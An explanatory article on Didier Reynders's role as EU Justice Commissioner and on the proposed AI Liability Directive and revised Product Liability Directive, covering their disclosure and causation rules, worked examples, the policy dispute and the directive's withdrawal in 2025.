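# Didier Reynders on the AI Liability Directive and EU AI Rules

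## Reynders's office and the liability problem he took up

Didier Reynders, born in Liège in 1958, is a Belgian politician of the Reformist Movement, the country's French-speaking liberal party. He was European Commissioner for Justice from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2024. The Commission is the European Union's executive and drafts nearly all EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then amend and adopt. Reynders matters to AI policy mainly because in September 2022 he presented the Commission's two proposals on who pays when an AI system causes harm. The revised Product Liability Directive became law, but the Commission moved to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) in February 2025, after he had left office.

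He came to the job after twenty years as a minister. The European Commission's archived profile page, *Didier Reynders*, lists him as Belgian finance minister from 1999 to 2011 and foreign minister from 2011 to 2019, with defence added for the last year. He trained as a lawyer, and one of his first posts was chief of staff to Jean Gol, a Belgian justice minister. In 2024 he ran for Secretary General of the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg human rights organisation separate from the EU, and lost to Alain Berset.

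In her *Mission letter* to Reynders, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2019) put him in charge of upholding the rule of law in the member states, cooperation between their civil and criminal courts, consumer protection, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In the one line about AI, she asked him to "contribute to the legislation on a coordinated approach on the human and ethical implications" of the technology. She did not mention liability. Reynders's own priorities were similar. He told Parliament that the rule of law would be his core task, according to Agence Europe's *Monitoring Rule of law, Didier Reynders' top priority*.

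"Reynders's proposals" is shorthand. According to the same letter, commissioners decide collectively, as a College, and von der Leyen expected all of them to take ownership of what they agreed. Reynders worked as a rule under the guidance of Věra Jourová, the Vice-President for Values and Transparency, and he shared the AI file with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. The two liability proposals of 2022, which the whole College adopted, were therefore as much Breton's and Jourová's as his, though what he said and wrote in their defence was his alone.

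### What he told Parliament in 2019

Parliament questions every nominee for commissioner before it votes on the College. Its Legal Affairs Committee asked Reynders in writing which laws he would propose to create a civil liability regime for AI. Reynders set out principles in *Réponses au questionnaire du Parlement européen à l’intention du commissaire désigné* but named no liability measure. He wrote that AI applications had to respect fundamental rights, and that because trust was a competitive advantage, protecting rights also served business interests. He wanted an approach that gave companies legal certainty and stable conditions for investment and won public acceptance.

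Members pressed him on liability again at his hearing on 2 October 2019. Some treated a liability law as something von der Leyen had promised for her first 100 days, although her promise concerned the human and ethical implications of AI. The committee chairs summarized his commitments in a letter published by the European Parliament (2019). For the first 100 days, he undertook to bring the ethical and human dimensions into AI policy. On civil liability, he promised to legislate if necessary. He also agreed to consider separate AI rules for transport, financial services and health care, and ways to adapt the rules for small firms. He therefore entered office uncommitted on whether a new liability law was needed, and the case for one had yet to be made.

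### Fault, defect and the burden of proof

Suppose a robotic lawnmower injures a neighbour's foot. If the owner let it run on an unfenced lawn where people were sitting, the neighbour has a claim based on fault. He must prove that the owner was careless, that he himself suffered damage, and that the carelessness caused it. If the owner did everything right but the manufacturer had fitted a bad sensor that failed to stop the blades, the neighbour can claim against the manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985. The directive imposes strict liability, so he need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but he must still prove the damage, a defect (the mower lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect) and the causal link between them.

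The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact. A party who bears it and cannot meet it loses on that point, even if their account is plausible. In both mower cases, the victim bears it. Lawmakers can lighten the burden with a rebuttable presumption, which means that once certain conditions are met, the court assumes the fact is true unless the other side disproves it.

Strict liability also has a tougher form, in which the victim can claim even if there was no defect. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a road accident, where the victim typically has a strict claim against the car's owner, a fault claim against the driver, and a product claim against the producer if the car was defective. In practice the victim claims from the owner's insurer, since motor insurance is compulsory, and the insurer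 can recover the money from the producer if a defect caused the crash. Much of the later argument about AI was over whether its operators should be strictly liable in the same way as car owners.

The 1985 law is a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere. No EU directive or regulation covered fault-based liability. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, pointed out that liability rules in the EU are mostly national and that product liability is one of the few harmonised areas.

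### What AI does to a claim

Suppose the mower has a camera and a neural network trained to tell grass from everything else. One company built the body, another trained the network, a third supplied the training images, and an update arrived overnight. The mower then runs over a foot that the network had classified as grass.

The neighbour's lawyer has to find a person who did something wrong, and the European Commission described the obstacles in its 2020 report. With so many firms and components involved, a victim may not discover whom to sue, and the expertise needed to find out may cost more than he can afford. The system is also autonomous, in that nobody specified its every step in advance. There may be no human act behind the particular error, and it is unclear what would count as fault in someone who merely relied on the machine. Machine-learning algorithms can also be difficult or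 impossible to understand, and a victim may have no access to the algorithm or its data unless the likely defendant cooperates.

Strict product liability removes only part of this burden. The neighbour no longer has to prove that an engineer was careless, but he still has to prove a defect and a causal link, and one misread image does not show that the mower is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

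The AI Act, the EU regulation in force since August 2024, applies at an earlier stage. It sets duties according to risk, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* outlines. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and make the systems adequately accurate and secure. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must follow the instructions and monitor the results. The Act's requirements do not compensate victims, but they create written duties and records that a victim could use in court if able to obtain them.

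### The groundwork of 2019 and 2020

Much of the analysis predated Reynders's term. The Commission had set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, came out on 21 November 2019, ten days before he took office. According to CR-online's summary, *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, the report's main conclusion was that the new technologies can make it harder for victims to claim compensation and that some existing allocations of liability are unfair or inefficient.

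The experts favoured strict liability for autonomous devices that move in public spaces and could do serious harm, such as driverless vehicles, drones and delivery robots. In other cases, they wanted to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. For instance, if an operator had broken a safety or cybersecurity rule, the burden of proof on fault and causation could shift to the operator. They also raised the problem of defendants who keep no logs or refuse to share them.

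On 9 January 2020 Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in Reynders's department, told the Legal Affairs Committee that the expert group's report did not represent the Commission's position and that the Commission did not have one yet, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo were more critical. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, they objected that the distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications could itself create legal uncertainty, and that the experts relied more on rules of evidence than on rules about who should be liable. The second objection applies at least equally to the AILD, which consisted almost entirely of rules of evidence.

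On 19 February 2020, day 81 of von der Leyen's first 100 days in office, the Commission published a White Paper on AI together with its liability report. The White Paper was a discussion paper. The European Commission (2020) included a separate section on liability in its public questionnaire, alongside sections on investment and options for regulation.

Besides the problems of proof, the European Commission found gaps in the 1985 directive. Software that steers a machine could count as a component of it, but stand-alone software was harder to classify, so a developer might not know whether it was legally a producer. Liability also depended on the product's state when the producer put it into circulation. Producers could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist then, or that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. They could use these defences when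 a product kept learning after its release or was hacked years later. A victim who had failed to install a safety update might also receive less compensation.

The report was tentative about remedies. The Commission asked for views on strict liability, perhaps coupled with compulsory insurance, for AI applications with a specific risk profile. For all other applications, which it expected to be the large majority, it was considering whether to adapt the burden of proving fault and causation. It conceded that existing laws could in principle cope with the new technologies, but worried that the combined effect of AI's features could leave some victims without compensation they deserved. This was a prediction, not based on a count of victims who had sued over AI and lost, and opponents of a new law would later criticize that lack of evidence.

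Reynders and Breton went before the Legal Affairs Committee the next day, 20 February, for a discussion centred on ethics and fundamental rights. In *Ethical considerations must come first in Europe’s AI strategy*, Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, welcomed that focus, and its coordinator on the committee, Karen Melchior, asked for legal clarity so that European companies could innovate. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reports that at an online seminar on 14 October, Reynders confirmed that the Commission intended to legislate on AI as early as the following year, and raised the opacity of hazardous applications and the idea of testing AI products before they go on sale. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and published its liability proposals in September 2022.

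### Parliament's request for strict liability

Parliament acted first, adopting a resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a database of its proceedings. As rapporteur, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, steered the text through committee. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) went beyond principles to include a complete draft law.

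Their draft was aimed at operators, meaning those who exercise some control over the risk of running an AI system. These included the person or firm that uses the system and benefits from it, as well as any company that supplies data and support in the background, unless product liability law already covered that company. Members compared operators to car owners. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for the harm those systems caused, and force majeure would be their only defense. They could not avoid liability by proving due diligence or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have to carry insurance.

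In return, the draft capped the operator's liability at two million euros for death or injury, and at one million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed in a single operation. If a delivery robot injured four people and each had losses of a million euros, each would receive half a million.

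For every other AI system, liability would still depend on fault, but the law would presume it. The operator could avoid liability by showing, for example, that he had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed the updates. In the mower case, the neighbour would no longer have to prove fault, which is the hardest part of the argument. The owner, who knows what he did, would have to show that he had been careful.

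The draft used "high-risk" in a different sense from the later AI Act. Members meant autonomous systems that could hurt people at random, such as strangers on a public square. They contrasted these with surgery in a hospital, where the patient has usually agreed to the use of the system. Software that sorts job applications fits that description poorly. The draft left the list of high-risk systems to an annex, which the Commission was to review at least every six months. Members admitted that such technology was still very rare, so the strict regime would have reached few systems at the start.

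Members also insisted on a regulation, so that the same rules would apply across the EU. The treaties let Parliament request a law but leave the drafting to the Commission. Von der Leyen had committed the Commission to responding to such requests with a proposal, as the European Parliamentary Research Service noted in 2019, and Reynders had promised in his written answers to work closely with Parliament on them. Neither pledge bound him to Parliament's text. The two proposals that came almost two years after Parliament's request were both directives, and the one written specifically for AI kept liability based on fault.

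## The two proposals of 2022 and Reynders's case for them

The Commission adopted both proposals on 28 September 2022, and Reynders, Breton and Jourová each issued a statement. EuPC's *New liability rules on products and AI to protect consumers* (2022), a copy of the press release, includes all three. Reynders argued that protecting people is good for business. He called proper standards of protection "the basis for consumer trust and therefore successful innovation", and said that drones or AI-run delivery services can only work when consumers feel safe. The Commission also argued that people harmed by AI should have the same protection as people harmed in any other way. Jourová made that promise at the launch, but Reynders did not repeat it in his statement.

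In *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries*, Kahn (2022) quotes a shorter version that Reynders gave reporters. "The principle is simple," Reynders said, explaining that the new rules apply when a product that runs on AI causes damage because its manufacturers, developers or users made an error. That is a fair description of the AILD but not of the revised PLD, which keeps strict liability.

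His examples were also awkward, because the expert group had wanted strict liability for drones and delivery robots. Under the AILD, a pedestrian suing a delivery robot's operator would still have had to prove fault.

### Easier proof first, strict liability later

The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) compares three policy options. The first would only ease the victim's burden of proof. The second would also introduce strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The third would start by easing the burden of proof and leave strict liability to a later review. The Commission rated the options on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality, and the third scored highest.

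Its main reasons for waiting were that national traditions on strict liability differ, and that AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. It had also listened to businesses in a public consultation, which closed in January 2022 and drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability with insurance, but most businesses considered it disproportionate. Businesses, particularly small ones, were more supportive of making proof easier, as long as the burden did not shift to them completely.

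The Commission therefore chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called the least interventionist tool, over reversing the burden of proof. Unlike Parliament's 2020 draft, the AILD required the victim to prove fault, except where a defendant disobeyed a court order to produce evidence.

Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law. The Commission would then have had another five years to review it and report on whether strict liability was needed. In the meantime, governments were to send the Commission data every year.

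The Commission cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. This supports Reynders's case for giving companies legal certainty, but it does not show that consumers would trust AI more if they could sue more easily. The Commission had ordered a separate behavioural study on that question.

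### Article 3: getting the evidence

The AILD covered fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Both individuals and companies could claim for any damage that national law compensates, including harm from discrimination and breaches of privacy. National law would still define fault, and member states could keep rules that were more favourable to victims.

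A victim making such a claim has to link the defendant's fault to the system's output, and the output to the damage. Article 3 would have helped the victim find the fault, and Article 4 would have helped link it to the output. The victim would have had to prove without help that the output caused the damage.

The AI Act gives injured people no right to see the records that companies must keep on high-risk AI systems. Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the provider or the deployer (the "user" in the proposal) to disclose them. Someone still deciding whether to sue could apply to the court only after asking the company for the evidence and being refused. Someone who had already sued could also seek evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

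The applicant had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. This required less than proof but more than a suspicion that the software was to blame. Even then, the court could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. It had to weigh the company's interest in its trade secrets, and could limit access to documents and hearings to a few people. The company could contest the order.

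If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. It would not apply if the defendant had only refused a private request from the victim before any court order.

### Article 4: the presumption of causality

Even with the records in hand, a victim may be unable to explain how a particular failing led a neural network to a particular output. Article 4 told courts to presume that connection if three conditions were met:

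1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The first two conditions exclude paperwork offences. A provider that fails to file a document with the authorities has broken a rule, but that rule is not meant to prevent physical injury, and the breach probably did not change what the machine did. The conditions do not exclude a case where an operator has a duty to keep a machine within a set area and the machine does damage outside it.

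For the provider of a high-risk AI system, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault:

- training the system on data that did not meet the Act's quality criteria
- designing it without the required transparency
- designing it so that people could not oversee it effectively
- failing to make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- failing to correct, withdraw or recall it immediately when it did not comply

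The court also had to consider the provider's risk management, including any decision not to take a precaution. A deployer was at fault if, for example, it ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data.

The Commission meant the presumption to offset the difficulty that AI adds to a case, so it made exceptions where it saw no such difficulty. For high-risk AI systems, the defendant could block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection. This rewarded companies that kept good records and handed them over. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the connection, though the claimant did not have to explain what made the system opaque.

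Private users would have had more protection. The presumption would not have applied to the owner of a robotic mower who only switched it on, though it might have applied to one who ignored the instructions about where to run it. Any defendant could have rebutted the presumption, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a haulage company uses software that scores job applications and automatically rejects those with low scores. The developer trained it on the past decisions of employers who had hired hardly anyone over 50. A 56-year-old dispatcher with twenty years' experience applies and receives a rejection four minutes later.

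She suspects age discrimination but needs evidence to make the claim plausible. The speed of the rejection suggests that no human read her application, and she meets every requirement in the advertisement. She also learns that the same software rejected two former colleagues her age, while a less experienced colleague of 30 got an interview. She asks the software firm for its records on the training data and for the log of her application. The firm refuses, so she goes to court. Recruitment software is a high-risk AI system, and the judge orders the firm to disclose the relevant parts of the records, which only her lawyer and an expert may read.

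The records show that the firm never checked whether older applicants were properly represented in the data. If the court agrees that this breached the AI Act's data rules, and that those rules are directly intended to protect people like her from discrimination, she has established fault. If the firm had defied the order, the court would have presumed the breach. She must also persuade the judge that the poor data are reasonably likely to have influenced her score. The hiring figures for older applicants help to show this.

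She still has to prove that the score caused her damage. The rejection was automatic, so the score plainly took away her chance of an interview, but eighty people applied and she might not have got the job anyway. National law determines whether she can recover anything for a lost chance, or for the discrimination itself.

If she succeeds on these points, the court presumes that the poor data caused the low score, and she doesn't have to explain how the model weighed her age. The firm can argue that the disclosed records and her expert are enough for her to prove the connection without the presumption. Or it can try to rebut the presumption by retraining the model on balanced data and showing that it still rejects her, for example because she has no licence for dangerous goods.

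If the software gives her the same low score, but a recruiter reads it, glances at her application and rejects her, the case falls outside the directive. Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excludes it because the damage comes from a human assessment and the AI system only supplied information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI, since the victim can trace the damage to a human act.

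That is true of a recruiter who forms an independent judgment, but it is much less convincing for one who reviews three hundred scores in an afternoon and follows nearly all of them. The dispatcher would still need to know why the software marked her down, but she would have lost both the AILD's right to evidence and its presumption. The AI Act requires human oversight of recruitment systems, and an employer that met this duty by having a recruiter sign off on each rejection could have left its applicants unable to rely on the AILD.

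### The revised Product Liability Directive and a household robot

Suppose a woman buys a household robot in 2027 that carries laundry and tidies rooms. The manufacturer is based outside the EU and sends software updates overnight. The morning after one update, the robot drives into her at the top of the stairs and she breaks her hip. The update has also corrupted the family photographs on a drive connected to the robot.

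She can use the revised PLD. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, count as components if they are within the manufacturer's control. Mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

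She can sue the robot's manufacturer and, if a defective component caused the accident, the component's manufacturer. Because the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither is in the EU, she can sue the company that handled storage and dispatch. A shop is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that appears to be the seller. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any one of them.

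Compensation covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The woman can claim her medical costs and lost earnings, and the cost of restoring the photographs unless she has a free backup. She cannot claim the price of the robot itself. The directive excludes property used only for work, and data used for work. Unlike Parliament's 2020 draft, it forbids financial caps.

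As under the 1985 directive, the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form she can understand. This rule applies to every product, whereas the AI Liability Directive's disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems. But manufacturers can also demand evidence from claimants, and the new directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

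The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. For example, a robot pushing its owner down the stairs may well be an obvious malfunction. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

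A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the woman faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. The directive's recitals cite machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

The manufacturer would normally have a defence if the robot was safe when it left the factory, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The manufacturer also remains liable even though the robot taught itself to take the stairs at speed, because it designed a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. If the woman had carelessly ignored a safety update, however, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

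A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect resulted from following legal requirements, or that nobody could have discovered it while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The second defence, called the development risk defence, may matter a good deal for AI, since developers do not always understand how their models will behave.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a navigation program is therefore not liable if it fails inside the robot, but a company that built it into the robot is. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in return and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

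Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If continuous learning changes an AI system so much that the law treats it as a new product, the ten years start again.

### Adoption and transposition

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's design but changed important details. In 2022 the Commission had described the revised PLD as a remedy for material losses, according to EuPC's *Questions & Answers* (2022). The final text adds non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, wherever national law compensates them. It also extends the cut-off for injuries that are slow to appear from the 15 years the Commission had proposed to 25. Member states may withhold the development risk defence, an option the Commission had wanted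 to abolish. The final text covers less data than the proposal, which excluded only data used exclusively for work.

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* dates the directive's signature to 23 October 2024, five weeks before Reynders left office, and its entry into force to 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The published text originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but an official correction changed the date to 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules continue to govern older products.

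Many governments were running late. According to the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted their laws by the summer of 2026. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

The directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, but the national versions already differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it, as current Finnish law does. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts also use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain.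 The directive does not expressly allow this, so the courts may have to decide whether it is permitted.

None of this helps the rejected dispatcher much. The recruitment software is a product and its developer is a manufacturer, but her claim fails on damage. Lost wages without an injury are pure economic loss, and the European Parliament and Council state in recital 24 that neither pure economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. If the rejection had made her ill and she had a diagnosis to prove it, she would have the right kind of damage, but she would then have to convince a court that software which scores job applications unfairly is also unsafe. She has a better claim based on fault, but because the AILD never became law, she has to bring it without the AILD's rules on evidence and causation.

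## Strict liability, easier proof or no new law: the dispute and the withdrawal

Critics on both sides attacked the Commission's middle course. Consumer groups objected on the day of the launch. Ursula Pachl, deputy head of BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, called the duty to prove an operator's fault "a real let down" in *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022). She predicted that the law would protect people better from a lawnmower that shreds their shoes than from a credit scoring system that discriminates against them.

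### The case for strict liability

The argument for strict liability rests on unequal access to information. A bank chooses its scoring software, earns money from it and can press the supplier for an explanation, while a rejected borrower has only a letter of refusal. If she must prove carelessness, she loses whenever the evidence is too technical or expensive to obtain, even if someone was careless. Strict liability places the loss on the party that can best prevent or insure against it. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), BEUC and other groups wrote that any new law should "at the very least include a non-fault based liability approach".

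Andrea Bertolini, who had earlier criticised the expert group for relying on rules of evidence, came to a similar view in a study for Parliament published on 24 July 2025. He found existing law inadequate for complex, opaque and autonomous systems, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. He wanted a separate strict liability regime for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. His regime would therefore cover recruitment software, which Parliament's 2020 draft probably would not have covered.

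However, strict liability fits accidents more easily than decisions. When a delivery robot breaks someone's leg, the injury shows that something went wrong, but a refused loan doesn't, because banks have good reasons to refuse many loans. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst distinguishes physical safety risks from risks to fundamental rights and argues that they may need different liability rules. She points out that, outside contracts, most legal systems compensate purely financial loss only if there is an additional element, such as fraud or other illegal behaviour. A strict liability rule for credit or hiring software would still need a test for wrongful decisions, and victims would have to show that the decisions against them were wrongful.

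### The case for no new law

Opponents answered that the EU had just passed two laws on the subject. The AI Act was meant to prevent harm, the revised PLD would compensate victims of defective software, and national fault law still covered everything else. Neither new law had taken full effect. A third, they argued, would make companies pay for lawyers and insurance before anyone knew what the first two had left unsolved.

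Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the opinion of Parliament's Internal Market Committee, called a directive at that stage "premature and unnecessary" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the same committee, thought product liability and national law gave consumers enough ways to claim. The committee also complained that the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. It feared that outside investors would fund lawsuits and that small firms would struggle with the cost.

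The complaint about evidence has merit, but a small number of lawsuits would not prove that few people had been harmed. The European Commission had argued in 2022 that high costs and long proceedings could deter victims from claiming at all.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, also opposed the directive. It later said that "multiple Member States" shared its concerns, but the governments' position is unclear. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent from the start. Kroet's *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say* reports that the member states still had no official position in April 2025. ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* names Poland and France as supporters of withdrawal. This is hard to reconcile with Poland's statement, as holder of the Council presidency, that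 it wanted to continue work on the text.

### Could victims have used the presumption?

Pachl said it would be "practically impossible" for consumers to use the new rules, which was too strong for her example of credit scoring. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so a borrower with a plausible claim could have used the AILD's disclosure rule. Her objection is stronger for the home assistants and personalised insurance prices she also mentioned. Home assistants and software that prices car insurance are not normally high-risk systems, so the AILD would have given those consumers no right to evidence.

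Cristina Frattone argued in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that even where that right applied, claimants would have had to make their case plausible before seeing the documents, which could have overwhelmed many of them. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption depended on "excessive difficulty" in proving causation, a vague phrase that courts in different countries could have interpreted differently.

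She also criticised the exclusion of cases where a human makes the final assessment, although she thought judges could have narrowed it. In its *Schufa* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who follows nearly every score would not be making his own assessment.

When asked to go further, the Commission said that reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks and could slow innovation.

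Strict liability would not have solved every problem of proof. The groups behind the 2025 letter called it unrealistic to expect a consumer to prove that a specific AI system caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim must still prove causation, so she would also need a presumption of causation.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive leaves out

The revised PLD does not cover discrimination, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy in themselves or the losses of businesses. For example, a bakery cannot claim under it when a faulty AI-controlled oven burns down the premises. A borrower also cannot use it against a bank that feeds outdated income figures into software that works properly, because the directive applies to manufacturers and suppliers, not to careless deployers. The 2025 letter stressed the gap for deployers, since victims deal directly with the bank, insurer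 or public authority.

In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, added the case of people who use generative AI to write their own applications, which then harm someone else even though the AI tool had no defect. He also listed failure to instruct users properly, but this is a weaker example because the revised PLD lets courts consider a product's instructions when they decide whether it is defective.

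National law covers many of these cases. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that victims of discriminatory AI have recourse under national law and that outcomes do not usually differ massively between countries. He may be right about the outcomes of cases that reach judgment, but the AILD was meant to help people who have a legal claim and lack the evidence to bring it.

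In 2022 the Commission answered that the two proposals formed a package because each dealt with a different type of liability. After the Commission withdrew one, that reasoning supported the critics.

### Does liability deter companies from using AI?

Both sides could cite the 2020 Ipsos survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle. A company may fear paying damages, so that more liability would deter it, or it may be unable to predict what it would owe, so that clearer rules would help. Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of companies, but it did so two years before the AILD was proposed, and managers' views of liability as an obstacle don't show how they would have reacted to the directive.

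The public consultation is weaker evidence. Its respondents chose to take part, and their answers largely followed their interests.

In a 2021 study, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that harmonising selected liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%, compared with doing nothing. The Commission put the additional market value at between €500 million and €1.1 billion. The gain was to come mainly from lower costs for legal advice, risk management and insurance planning under more uniform rules. But the AILD would have harmonised only parts of the law of evidence. Frattone expected companies to still need experts in each country's law, and therefore thought that victims would gain more than businesses.

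Supporters sometimes cited a far larger sum. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told the law firm Simmons & Simmons that, according to Parliament's research service, an overhaul of EU civil liability could add up to €498.3 billion to the economy by 2030. That is more than 400 times the Commission's upper figure, but the estimate covers an overhaul of the whole regime, so it is little evidence of the AILD's value.

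Zenner also argued that the directive would have cost companies little, since it applied only after harm had occurred and required no change to a product's design. This understates the cost, because a company that expects lawsuits buys more insurance and keeps better records before anything goes wrong. The Commission wanted companies to take such precautions, because it saw liability as an incentive to obey safety rules. None of this evidence measures the AILD's likely effect on the use of AI. The Commission's forecast at least identifies a way companies might have gained, but the gain is small and depends on more harmonisation than the text clearly offered.

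### One directive and 27 legal systems

In 2022 the Commission called a directive the most suitable instrument. It warned that companies would otherwise face 27 liability regimes, and noted that national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. By April 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was arguing against the proposal on the grounds that it was a directive. "With a directive, member states implement the rules in different ways," she told Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, adding that she preferred regulations.

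She had a point. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault, so the promise in the 2025 letter of a move from 27 regimes to a single harmonised one was exaggerated. Her objection supports choosing a regulation over a directive, but it does not show that no EU rules are better than a few. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal made the law more complicated for companies because it left them with 27 national regimes.

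Parliament had asked for a regulation in 2020, and its research service recommended one in a supplementary impact assessment of 19 September 2024. According to the European Parliament's record of the file, the researchers wanted the regulation to cover liability for software in general, with a wider scope that included general-purpose AI and a mixture of strict and fault-based liability. They also criticised the Commission for analysing too few policy options, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. The study gave Parliament a third model when the first two were already in dispute.

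Frattone contrasts two judgments that give some idea of how countries vary. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit agency's scoring formula as a trade secret. In 2020, a court in The Hague found that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The comparison shows that a claimant's access to the workings of a system can depend on where she sues and under which law. It does not show that the two courts would have decided the same claim differently, because they had different questions before them.

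### From stalled talks to withdrawal

Parliament and the Council put the AILD aside until they had finished the AI Act. On 24 July 2024, while Reynders was still in office, the European Commission's staff sent governments a version that matched the Act's final wording, with "deployers" in place of "users". According to Sasdelli, it also increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI. Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe that work on the file then paused for a time under Hungary's Council presidency, before Poland took over in January 2025 and made it a priority.

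Voss, who was again steering the text through Parliament, planned to publish his draft in June 2025 and expected a plenary vote in February 2026. He had only just begun consulting industry when the Commission adopted its work programme on 11 February 2025. In it, the Commission listed the AILD for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider another proposal or a different approach.

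Reynders had left office ten weeks earlier. He appears to have made no public comment on the decision.

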